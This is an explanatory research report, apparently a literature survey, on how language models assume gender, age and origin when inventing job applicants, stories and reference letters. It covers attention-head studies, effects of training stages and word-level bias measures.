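If a few components inside a model linked jobs to genders, researchers could trace how the skew gets from the training text into the letter, and perhaps correct it in those components. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) looked for such components in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to the place where the model is about to write the next one.

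The researchers used 5,083 short openings such as "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". They paired each opening with one that called for the opposite pronoun, in this case "The man said that". They ran the model on both, then ran it on the "nurse" sentence again while replacing the output of one attention head with its output from the "man" sentence. If "he" became much more likely, that head must have carried information about gender.

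One of their methods measures the effect as the relative change in b, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. Suppose that "she" normally has a probability of 60% and "he" 20%, so b is 0.33. After the replacement, "she" has 50% and "he" 30%, so b is 0.6. The effect is 0.6 / 0.33 − 1, or about 0.8, a rise of about 80%. Each head's score is the average effect over all the sentences.

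Three search methods agreed fairly well. Five attention heads were in the top ten of all three, and most of the heads the methods selected were in the last four layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that these heads pass gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence. If so, the association itself could be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the earlier layers that process the word "nurse".

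The researchers tested whether the heads affected more than these openings by training them further on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Training the ten heads found by one search method lowered the model's score on CrowS-Pairs from 0.58 to 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no preference for stereotypes. Training ten randomly chosen heads didn't lower the score. The heads found by the search were therefore relevant to the bias, but more than half of the measured bias remained.

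On WinoBias, the same ten heads improved the score by less than 1%. Training all the attention components in the last four layers improved it by about 4%. Training the entire model improved it by about 5%, but made GPT-2 much worse at predicting ordinary text. The choice of test evidently affects which components seem to matter. An earlier study by Vig and colleagues, which relied partly on WinoBias, found the important heads in GPT-2's middle layers instead of its last ones.

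The comparison sentences are also a weakness, because "The man said that" states a gender that "The nurse said that" only suggests through a stereotype. The test would therefore pick out any head that carries information about gender, even one with no particular connection to stereotypes. *GKnow* (2026) also distinguishes words whose meaning includes a gender, such as "woman", from words that have only a social association with one, such as "nurse". If a model uses the same components for both, switching them off to prevent stereotypes could also stop it from using a gender the applicant has stated. For example, an applicant who has written "je suis diplômée", which is feminine, might get a masculine letter.

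Later research has not found a single location for bias that holds for all models. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which biased attention was concentrated in the middle and late layers and in a few heads. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that bias-related neurons, which are smaller components than heads, are similarly concentrated in the final layers, though some models also have them in the first layers.

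*Bias after Prompting* compared how heads respond when the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence fits the stereotype for the job and when it doesn't. The differences were by far the largest in the first and ninth layers. The heads' activity also hardly changed when the researchers presented the same sentences in a prompt, which may be one reason prompting changed the bias so little. But the comparison only measured activity, and a head can respond to a pronoun without influencing what the model writes next. The replacement experiments on GPT-2 are better evidence of that influence, even though GPT-2 is far smaller and older than any current chatbot.

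Locating a component in the model also doesn't show which training documents shaped it. To find that out, a study would have to change the pronouns in the training text, retrain the model and check whether the same attention heads behave differently.

### How far does this establish the cause?

Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect in the standard way, as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. The data may be one of several causes, and changing it needn't remove the behaviour. By this definition, pronouns in the training text cause occupational stereotypes in base models, since altering them changed the bias in both the Pythia and OLMo 2 families. But the documents researchers have identified so far explain only part of that bias.

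The evidence about an overall default is weaker. The Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments used tests of stereotypes, which don't measure such a default. The artificial corpora varied the overall balance, but this made no consistent difference. The most direct support is still de Vassimon Manela and colleagues' experiment with gender-swapped sentences, which reduced BERT's skew.

None of these experiments had a model write a letter. It is reasonable to expect an effect in letters, because writing "he" in a reference depends on the same kind of word probabilities as choosing "him" in a test sentence. But Lum and colleagues found that bias scores on sentence tests poorly predicted bias in longer texts, so the size of the effect could be quite different. To measure it, a researcher could have the OLMo 2 models with and without altered pronouns each continue the opening lines of a few thousand references,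 then count how many describe a man.

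## Do newer models still assume a man in English, and what changed?

When a recent model invents a worker for an English story or profile, the worker is usually a woman. The same model may still call a talking bear "he" or make almost every carpenter a man, so the masculine default of older models hasn't simply become a feminine one. The result depends on the job, the kind of text, and how researchers count.

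### Women as main characters

Women were typically 65% to more than 80% of the main characters in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected from ten recent models, whereas men were the main characters in 82% of stories by the much older GPT-2 XL. The recent models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The surplus of women went well beyond jobs that people associate with women. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 jobs, while men did so in only five. Lawyers were mostly women too, although people rate the job as neutral or slightly masculine. For every model, men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median job, compared with 47% in US labour statistics.

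*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) found a similar surplus of women in characters written by 12 models from six developers. Some requests asked for a profile of a character with a certain job, and others gave only a personality trait or a motto, such as "I am emotional". The male characters mostly had stereotypically male jobs or traits.

*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) covers invented personas and biographies. Women also outnumbered men across occupations in these texts, but the models described women and men differently. Mickel and colleagues therefore warn against treating a larger number of women as proof that a bias has gone.

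### More women, but in much the same order

A model can write about many more women without changing which jobs it treats as the most masculine. Suppose that some change in training triples the odds of a woman in every job (the starting shares are invented):

| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 14% |
| Engineer | 20% | 43% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 75% |
| Nurse | 90% | 96% |

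Lawyers have gone from an even split to mostly women, but the four jobs are still in the same order.

To compare the order of jobs in the stories with people's ratings and with the actual workforce, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which checks two rankings pair by pair. If A is the number of pairs of jobs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then (leaving ties aside)

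τ = (A − D) / (A + D)

τ is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the ten models, it was 0.65 for people's ratings and 0.56 for the workforce. This means the stories matched the ratings on about 82% of pairs and the workforce on about 78%.

All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce, but the difference isn't large, at about 1.5% of pairs for GPT-4o. The workforce ranking is also coarser, because the labour statistics group writers and authors together while the ratings separate them. The stories clearly order jobs by gender, but it is less certain that this order reflects stereotypes rather than the real division of work, since the ratings and the workforce ranking have a lot in common.

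### One gender per job

When a model's workers average 70% women across jobs, it is often because most jobs have nearly all women and the rest nearly all men, rather than a mixture in every job. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, using a form that included name and gender. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000.

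In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender, and Gemini 89%. A user who asks for another sample will therefore usually get a person of the same gender.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles had the gender that is in the minority among real workers. Women were the majority of the profiles in 20 of those 27. Women are 23% of chefs in the United States but were 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. In Gemini's profiles, women were 85% of software developers (20% in reality) and 78% of engineers (15% in reality). Men were overrepresented mainly in manual jobs, such as truck driving, construction and electrical work.

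The study's overall estimates are hard to reconcile. For a typical occupation, where 36% of real workers are women, a regression predicts a share of women in the profiles that is 7 to 11 points higher for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 8 points lower for Gemini. Yet the estimate for all four models together is 6 points lower, close to Gemini's alone. When most occupations are almost entirely male or female, the fitted curve is very steep in the middle, so a few occupations can probably move the estimate from above the real share to below it. The plain averages show a modest surplus of women, and the figures for individual jobs are more informative than any of these summaries.

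Job titles can matter even within one profession. The naming test in *Can AI Judge You?*, the Indian hiring audit from November 2026, covered four models and gives women's share of the invented names for two medical specialties:

| Model | Orthopaedic surgeons | Obstetricians and gynaecologists |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.24% | 99.97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.13% | 99.36% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.00% | 91.13% |
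| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06% | 98.58% |

These models are the most recent in any of the studies here, and they almost always assume that an orthopaedic surgeon is a man. A test that used only the word "doctor" could miss this. Three of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested made most doctors women, although that was in an American setting. Because the two specialties are an extreme contrast, they are good evidence of an occupational stereotype but little evidence of the models' overall default.

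### Where men still predominate

GPT-4o wrote mostly about women in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. Two other studies of the same model found the opposite, because they asked for different texts and counted different things.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a sentence in which a talking animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. Across 23,800 short stories, the models called the animal "he" in 40.6% and "she" in 2.2%. In the rest, they used "it" or only repeated a phrase such as "the pig".

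In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for a simple story that a child could understand. The prompt didn't mention a job. They counted all the gendered words in each story, including names. Male words made up 69% to 73% of these words for four of the models and close to half for the smallest. By this method, a story about a girl with a father and two brothers could easily count as mostly male.

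| Task for GPT-4o | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a story about a named worker (Chen and colleagues) | Main character's name | Men's share 19 points lower than in the workforce |
| Simple children's story (Masoudian and colleagues) | All gendered words | 72% male |
| Story about a talking animal (Finkley and colleagues) | Pronouns for the animal | 40% masculine, 3% feminine, 57% neither |

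The counting method explains some of the contrast between the first two rows, but it doesn't explain the third, because Finkley and colleagues counted only pronouns that referred to the main character. The task must matter too. The requests that produce mostly women usually ask for a person with a job, and often for a name or gender, while the animal story requires none of these.

Human habits might explain the masculine animals. A survey gave 1,327 people almost the same sentence, always with the river, and they wrote "he" in 40% of stories and "she" in 13%. The models wrote "she" in only 2.8% of their river stories, about a fifth as often as people did. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have worked on stories about people in different occupations but haven't thought about animals. That would fit the results, though the study includes no information about what developers did.

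Newer models did not consistently use "he" less often in this test. GPT-5.1 used "he" in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, mainly because it wrote fewer gender-neutral stories. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, in 85% of stories, but still wrote "he" more than three times as often as "she".

The film and podcast scripts in the study by Kazemi and colleagues don't fit this division between workers and other characters. Many of the scripts were about people at work, but most models leaned towards men in them.

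### Twenty-four stories at once

The male default almost disappeared when Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for 24 stories about 24 professionals in a single prompt, which also told the models to give each character an ethnicity and a gender. In their paper, *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, the stories produced this way had nearly equal numbers of men and women.

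Within one long answer, the earlier characters are part of the text the model is continuing. After three women in a row, a man may become more likely, since lists of invented people tend to vary. This correction doesn't happen across separate conversations. If each new story has a 75% chance of a female character, 24 separate requests will produce about 18 women, while a model that alternates genders within one answer will produce 12 women among 24 characters.

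Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The batch result is more relevant to an employer who wants two dozen sample candidates for a training manual. For a manager who asks for one reference letter, the separate conversations are a better guide.

### Following OLMo 3 through its training

To find out which step in training changes the default, Gadhia and colleagues compared four saved copies of one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish each stage:

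1. The base model.
2. A copy after training on about 2.1 million requests with example answers.
3. A copy after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.
4. A copy after training on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically.

Each copy wrote short narratives about people in 15 jobs, from carpenter and mechanic to nurse and secretary. The prompts said whether the person had been to university but not whether the person was a man or a woman. With four temperature settings and 20 texts for every combination, this gave 9,600 narratives. The researchers then estimated how much each stage had changed the odds of a female character, leaving out the narratives without a recognisable gender:

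| Stage | Odds compared with the base model | 95% range | Share of women if the base model's were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preferences | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

(The last column is only an illustration, since the real share varied greatly between jobs.)

At every stage of post-training, the model chose women more often than the base model did. Thaler and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first OLMo model, so it now holds for two generations. The steady climb from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain, because the ranges overlap so much that the differences between the last three copies could be chance.

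As in the study by Thaler and colleagues, part of the first and largest step may also come from a change of wording, because the base model received a text to continue and the other three received a request. The last three copies all received the same prompts, so comparing them avoids this problem, but the effect among them is small and uncertain.

The prompts also told every copy to fill in missing details, giving name, gender and ethnicity as examples, so a narrative that left the gender open would have ignored part of the instructions. The experiment therefore shows which gender OLMo 3 chooses when it has to choose, but not how often it would specify one unprompted. In the animal stories, where the prompt didn't ask for a gender, OLMo 3 mostly avoided one.

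The job still mattered far more than the stage of training. The odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 80% of the artists were women, about 2% of the carpenters would be, and tripling the odds would raise that to only 7%. A university education doubled the odds of a woman in the same job. This resembles the profiles from van der Linden and colleagues, in which women gained most in high-status professions and men in manual work.

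The regression assumes that post-training multiplies the odds by the same amount in every job, as in the invented example with carpenters and nurses, so it would show the same order of jobs even if the order had changed. The separate figures for each job are better evidence that the stereotypes survived. In those figures, women exceeded their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the excess grew at each stage.

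Post-training led to more narratives about women when the prompt left the gender open, but Gadhia and colleagues also wrote prompts that stated it. They measured how much the content of these narratives varied from one text to the next. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men. After post-training, they were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men, because the narratives about men had gained much more variety.

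### Did the example answers contain more women?

The example answers used to train OLMo 3 contain only 7.7% more female words than male words (2,412,130 against 2,239,724), so 52% of the gendered words are female. A model that copied this mixture would end up close to balance, so copying does not explain why OLMo 3's odds of choosing a woman more than doubled.

The passages that mention the 15 occupations explain the result even less well. Most of these jobs appear more often with men than with women, so copying the passages should have led the model to make more of its workers men.

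However, the researchers labeled the workers' gender using only the user's request in each example, not the answer, which is what developers usually train a model to produce. If users mostly mentioned male engineers but the answers invented engineers called Sarah and Maria, the labels would miss the text that could have taught the model to choose women. The data are public, so a researcher could look for invented workers in the answers and count them separately.

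### Why did the base model already choose women?

Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 3 base model's texts already had a higher share of women than the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. This is surprising, because older corpora and the first OLMo base model's texts overrepresented men alongside jobs.

Women can be overrepresented in the narratives without being a majority. If they are 3% of mechanics in the workforce but 10% in the narratives, they are overrepresented, although most of the mechanics are still men. Random errors would tend to raise women's share in jobs with very few women but lower it in jobs with very few men, so they can't explain why women are overrepresented in nearly every job.

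The researchers' choice of the 15 jobs for the main experiment doesn't explain the excess either. They deliberately included some jobs that are mostly male in reality but mostly female in the base model's texts. That could exaggerate the average for those 15 jobs, but it couldn't produce an excess across all 84.

The prompt is a more promising explanation. The base model had to continue a text that introduced a story about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, and mentioned gender and ethnicity as details to fill in. A base model continues a document the way similar documents continue, and documents with this kind of introduction may feature women more often than ordinary web pages do. Thaler and colleagues used plainer openings. Giving both sets of openings to both base models would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

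The other main possibility is that the training text has changed. The web has filled with more model-written text since chatbots became popular, and developers also add such text to their training data on purpose. If assistants write mostly about female workers, a new base model could learn the habit before any post-training. The dates fit, since GPT-2 XL and the first OLMo base model favoured men and the much later OLMo 3 base model favoured women. But this compares only three models, with different prompts, and Gadhia and colleagues didn't examine the base model's training text.

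### Which explanations have evidence?

Researchers often suggest that developers balanced the genders deliberately. Chen and colleagues consider this likely, and van der Linden and colleagues point to reports that Google tuned Gemini for diversity. Mickel and colleagues also see signs that interventions have changed models' gender distributions over time. All of this evidence is indirect, because researchers are inferring developers' intentions from what the models write.

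Developers may have intended to include more women and overshot, but that is a guess. A successful attempt at equal numbers would not produce 80% women, or occupations in which every profile has the same gender. A rule against stereotypes doesn't fit well either, because it should have produced more male nurses as well as more female engineers. In the profiles from van der Linden and colleagues, the share of women rose even in nursing and childcare.

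Asking a model to explain its output doesn't help establish the cause. When Dimgba and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 why so few of its managers were White, it generated the explanation that it "might have been attempting to correct this historical imbalance". A model produces such explanations the same way as any other text, and Dimgba and colleagues don't treat this one as a report of what happened inside the model.

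Preference data could create a surplus of women without anyone intending it. In the standard theory of preference training, the new probability of a text is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the text's reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose that two stories are identical except for the character's gender, and that the one about a woman has a slightly higher reward, by an amount d. Training then multiplies the odds of a woman by e^(d/β). If d/β is 0.18, the odds rise by 20%, which is about the size of OLMo 3's step from 2.31 to 2.77. With a small β, even a tiny difference in reward is enough.

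The formula also shows why the order of jobs could stay the same. If the advantage d is equal in every job, the odds change by the same factor everywhere, so the most masculine job remains the most masculine. Pikuliak adds that in this kind of training, answers are judged one at a time, usually without regard to the overall mixture. A rater may see nothing wrong with a story about a female engineer, and nobody notices that the next 50 engineers are women too.

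There is some direct evidence that preferences have an effect. In the first OLMo model, women's share rose by 19 points with the example answers and by about another 17 at the preference stage. Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers leaned less towards men than the rejected ones. In OLMo 3, most of the measured increase came before the preference stage. Preferences probably contribute, but they can't explain the earlier increases or the base model's choices.

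Machine-written text in the training data could explain more of the facts than the other two ideas, but none of these studies tested it. Pikuliak found that models from different developers have strikingly similar biases, including the surplus of female characters, and notes that developers sometimes train on their competitors' output. The models also share ordinary web text, but judging by the older corpora, that should lead to more male workers. Training on other assistants' output would pass on the surplus of women, and could do so through the base model's training text as well as the example answers. It wouldn't explain how the surplus arose in the first assistant. To test the idea, a developer could train two small base models, one with machine-written text and one without, and compare the workers in the texts they generate.

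The best-supported claim so far is that post-training increases the share of women among invented workers, at least in the two OLMo families. It is still unclear which part of the training data causes the increase.

### From story characters to application templates

None of these experiments included a prompt for an English application template. GenderBench includes reference and motivation letters, but its prompts specify whether the person is a man or a woman, so they test how a model describes each gender rather than which one it assumes.

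The results may apply to some documents better than others. A sample résumé needs an invented person with a name and a job, like the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, so a feminine default is plausible there, at least for professional jobs. But in a reference template with a blank for the name, the model only has to pick a pronoun, and models in the ProText trial added "he" more often than "she" when the noun gave no hint of gender. The same chatbot could therefore assume a woman in a sample résumé for a warehouse supervisor and a man in a reference for the same job.

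A model could also avoid choosing a gender by writing "they" or "[Name]", so a test of templates would have to count neutral texts too.

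## What else does a model assume about an applicant?

Besides a name and a gender, a complete sample résumé needs a degree or a school, a graduation year, some jobs and a length of experience. A model that has to write the whole text will invent all of these. That is how the imaginary warehouse supervisor at the start of this report got eight years of experience in logistics.

Some of these details are defaults, and others are reactions to a name the user typed, such as Maria or Gregory. Most researchers have studied the reactions, because it is easy to swap names and compare the results.

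### Age and experience

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied both. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, write nearly 40,000 American résumés for 54 occupations. The list ran from bookkeeper to astronaut, with many jobs in science and the arts and hardly any manual trades. They used three kinds of request:

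- No name: a résumé for someone applying for the job (2,700 résumés).
- Gender chosen by the model: the same request, but the résumé had to state whether the applicant was male or female (another 2,700).
- A given name: one of 16 women's or 16 men's names, with 20 résumés for each name and occupation (34,560).

The women's and men's names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Perceived age matters because the name Dorothy sounds older than Madison, regardless of what a model associates with women in general.

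With given names, the women's résumés differed from the men's as follows:

| Detail | Women compared with men | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Relevant experience | 0.92 years less | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The ranges follow from the published t statistics, since an estimate divided by its t statistic gives the standard error. They are probably a little too narrow, because each name accounts for 1,080 résumés that may resemble each other.

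A gap of 1.6 years is too small to notice in a single résumé, but it has little basis in the workforce. In the US statistics that Guilbeault and colleagues cite, working women and men are about the same age, and occupations with more women don't have younger workers. The statistics don't include ages by gender within each occupation, so a few of the 54 jobs could have a real gap.

Compared with the résumés without a name, the women's résumés described younger, less experienced applicants, and the men's described older, more experienced ones.

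When the model chose the gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation and had graduated 1.2 years earlier. One default can therefore affect another. If p is the share of women among the invented applicants, their average age is

p × (women's average age) + (1 − p) × (men's average age)

A rise in p from 50% to 80%, which is about what some newer models show in stories, would lower the average age by only about 0.4 years (0.3 × 1.3).

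All three requests asked for a date of birth, which American résumés normally leave out, so the experiment shows which age the model picks when it has to give one. Graduation dates and years of experience are more relevant to ordinary users, because real résumés often include them.

### Did the model prefer older men?

Guilbeault and colleagues then had the same model score every résumé from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score. After adjusting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points. At that rate, being made 1.6 years younger in the first stage would lower women's scores by less than a tenth of a point.

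Each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men. Guilbeault and colleagues note that young men may be at a disadvantage too.

It isn't clear that age itself raised the scores. The older applicants' résumés also showed longer careers, which a recruiter would normally count in their favour. To separate the effects of age and career length, the researchers would have needed to change the date of birth in otherwise identical résumés.

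### Where might the age gap come from?

The same study offers some evidence about training text. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how closely GPT-2 Large associates 3,495 words for people, such as "intern" or "chief of staff", with each gender and with youth or old age. Words with more masculine associations also tended to have older ones (correlation 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results.

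This correlation is very high, but it compares different roles. Text may associate interns with women and board chairmen with older men without describing female accountants as younger than male ones. Photographs of celebrities come closer to comparing individuals. On the film website IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, based on their actual dates of birth. Articles about the same people could repeat that pattern, though the study doesn't trace it from any article to a résumé.

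### The standard applicant is a recent graduate

The 32 names came from an earlier experiment with an older model, GPT-3.5. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked it for ten résumés for each name and labelled all 320 by hand. Eight of the names were Black, eight Hispanic, eight Asian and eight White, and half were women's. The researchers told the model that the person was applying for a position in the United States, but not which one, so it had to invent the career as well.

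The women's résumés had about 16 months less experience than the men's. That gap could have come from the kinds of jobs the model chose for women. Guilbeault and colleagues ruled that out by comparing people in the same occupation, and still found a gap of 11 months. Among applicants with Asian names in the earlier study, women had no less experience than men.

But the résumés had a lot in common, whatever the applicant's name. Every applicant had a bachelor's degree, and none had a higher one. All had graduated between 2010 and 2022, 72% of them in 2018 or later. 94% of the résumés listed an internship. The most common fields were business, computing, administration and retail. None of the jobs was in health care, manufacturing, transport, farming or food service.

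These details look like a true default even though every request contained a name. If the names had caused them, they would differ between Keisha Towns and Chad Nichols, but the model gave both a degree. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a bias in age and education, and it was far more uniform than any gender difference.

The wording of the request probably contributed to this, since it required an education section and allowed no more than three jobs, which leaves little room for a 30-year career. Sample résumés on careers sites may also be mostly for students and recent graduates.

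Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write 80 résumés with "Anonymous" or "Anonymized" in place of a name. Most of these contained placeholders instead of details and no dates, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. GPT-4o mini gave nameless applicants a full set of dates, but the request had specified them. Whether a model assumes an age evidently depends on how complete a text the user asks for.

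### Names and origin

GPT-3.5 often treated people with Asian or Hispanic names as immigrants. Spanish appeared in 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names. Of the 80 résumés for Asian names, 45% mentioned languages, most often Mandarin (18 résumés) and Japanese (11). Résumés for White and Black names seldom mentioned languages, and those that did usually mentioned Spanish as a second language.

The invented schools and employers are better evidence that the model assumes an applicant is an immigrant than Spanish skills are, since speaking Spanish doesn't make someone an immigrant. Fifteen of the résumés for Asian names included education and work in Asia, and three for Hispanic names included both in Mexico. There were none like this for White or Black names. One résumé for a Hispanic woman listed her as a "Green Card holder". Armstrong and colleagues had deliberately chosen names that were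 unlikely to suggest an immigrant.

The totals may depend on a few names. Only one of the eight Asian names, Kenji Yoshida, is Japanese, and its ten résumés probably account for most of the 11 that mention the Japanese language. Some of the other names, such as Harry Wu, combine an English first name with a Chinese surname and might have produced quite different résumés. With eight names per group, the study shows that the model reacts this way to some names but not how common the reaction is.

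The jobs followed stereotypes too. Most engineering and computing jobs went to men, especially those with Asian names, and most administrative and retail jobs went to women. No one with a Black name got an engineering job, though there were only 23 such jobs.

*Can AI Judge You?*, the Indian hiring audit, tested a default instead, by having models invent the names. The models used surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes less often than other surnames. These are the official categories for groups that have historically faced severe discrimination in India. They make up roughly a quarter of the population, so their surnames would be a minority in a representative sample too. The result shows underrepresentation only if the models used these surnames less than about a quarter of the time.

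### "Warm" women and "role model" men

Two references can describe the same career but leave different impressions. Researchers distinguish agentic language, which presents someone as assertive and in charge ("leader", "confident"), from communal language, which presents someone as caring and cooperative ("warm", "helpful"). Earlier studies of human-written letters found more agentic language about men and more communal language about women.

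The letters for Kelly and Joseph come from the smaller of two experiments by Wan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from only a name, gender, age and occupation. The researchers divided the odds of each kind of word in the men's letters by its odds in the women's. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 1.00 for professional words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life. The average contrast was therefore much milder than the one between "natural leader" and "well-liked member".

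The larger experiment is closer to how people use chatbots, because the model received a biography to work from. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from them, and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. Three programs then classified each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

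The published t statistics can be converted into standard deviations, assuming that half the letters were for men:

| Share of sentences that were | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Positive | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Agentic | 0.27 | 0.26 |

(The figures show how much higher the men's letters scored than the women's.)

The differences in formality for ChatGPT and positivity for Alpaca are small enough that they could be due to chance. Men's letters are clearly more agentic than women's in both models, but the difference is moderate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

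Wan and colleagues trained the program that recognises agentic sentences on examples written by ChatGPT, so this measurement partly reflects how ChatGPT writes agentic language.

The most distinctive words don't fit the stereotype perfectly either. ChatGPT described women as "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", and men as "respectful" and "reputable" but also "humble", "generous" and "kind". Many of the biographies seem to be about actors and other performers, which may explain some of the words about looks.

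### What the letters added to the biographies

A reference usually contains praise that isn't in the biography, such as that someone is a joy to work with. Wan and colleagues used another program to find sentences the biography didn't support. In the women's letters, these invented sentences were less agentic than the letter as a whole. The researchers concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they invent details.

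The published tests don't support that conclusion very well. For women, the researchers tested only whether the invented sentences were less agentic, and for men, only whether they were more agentic. The p-value for men was 1.00 in both models, which in a one-sided test means that the difference ran strongly in the opposite direction. The invented sentences were therefore less agentic in the men's letters too.

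A simple explanation for this is that a biography mostly lists achievements, while the sentences a model adds are mostly general praise, whoever the letter is about. To show amplification, the researchers would have to compare the gap between men and women in the invented sentences with the gap in the rest of the letter.

### When the differences ran the wrong way

*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, 2024) tested whether such differences depend on the request. Research assistants generated 1,400 letters with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, each in a new session. For six requests, they used 100 popular men's names and 100 popular women's names from the past century. A standard program then counted words from fixed lists. The predictions, recorded before the experiment began, were that award letters would use more agentic words for men and more communal words for women, and that letters for research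 positions would show no difference.

| Letter for | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| An early career award | More for men | No clear difference |
| A kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| A research position in Colorado | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| An award for an outstanding biological scientist | More for women | More for women |
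| An award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | More for women | More for women |

The communal difference was absent in three requests, but it never reversed. The agentic difference changed direction when the request became longer and more specific. Since the longer requests also had different content, the experiment can't show whether length or content caused the change.

Even the same request gave conflicting results. In letters for an early career award, women got fewer agentic words than men across the 200 names. But in 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James, written for the same award, Mary got more agentic words, as well as more communal ones. A study that used only one name for each gender could have reached the opposite conclusion.

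Other differences were more stable. In five of the six requests, women's letters contained more words for social relationships, such as "family" and "friend". Kaplan concludes that the model reproduces stereotypes about women more reliably than stereotypes about men, and the table seems to support this. Wan and colleagues found a clearer agentic difference with a similar model, but they used biographies and judged whole sentences, so the results aren't directly comparable.

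Tone can also differ in first-person text. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude model write interview answers for applicants with men's and women's names in 60 jobs. The men's answers contained more language about achievement, power and risk, and the women's more about emotions and other people. The pattern was similar in all three models. The tone of an English cover letter could therefore vary with the applicant's name, even if the letter never uses "he" or "she".

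### Strong associations, equal cover letters

*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found no such disadvantage in the quality of cover letters. GPT-4 strongly associated jobs with genders, for example surgeons with men and nurses with women, but the cover letters it wrote for male and female applicants were equally strong. It also gave equal ratings to information from men and women, which human evaluators often fail to do.

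This is good evidence against the common assumption that if a model links surgeons with men, it must also write a weaker letter for a woman who wants to be a surgeon. It fits with the poor match Lum and colleagues found between short tests and realistic tasks.

The letters could still differ in tone, though. One might stress leadership and the other teamwork, and a reader could find them equally convincing. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, because Wan and Kaplan studied references, which are a different kind of text.

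### Applications for real job advertisements

*Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT* comes closer to testing a default, because the requests contained a job advertisement and no description of the applicant. In April 2024, GPT-3.5 wrote an application for each of more than 33,000 LinkedIn advertisements. The study tested whether the applications were more masculine or feminine in style than the advertisements.

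To measure this, a program hides one word at a time and has a second language model rank words from a feminine and a masculine list by how well they would fit the gap. The score for each gap is

(average rank of the feminine words) − (average rank of the masculine words)

Rank 1 is the best fit, so a positive score means masculine words fit better. Suppose the gap is in "I am a ___ worker", and the second model ranks "confident" first, "active" second, "attentive" third and "caring" fourth. The feminine words have an average rank of 3.5 and the masculine words 1.5, so the score is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. A text's score is the average over all its words. On a sample of advertisements, these scores agreed well with the judgement of six experts (rank correlation 0.85).

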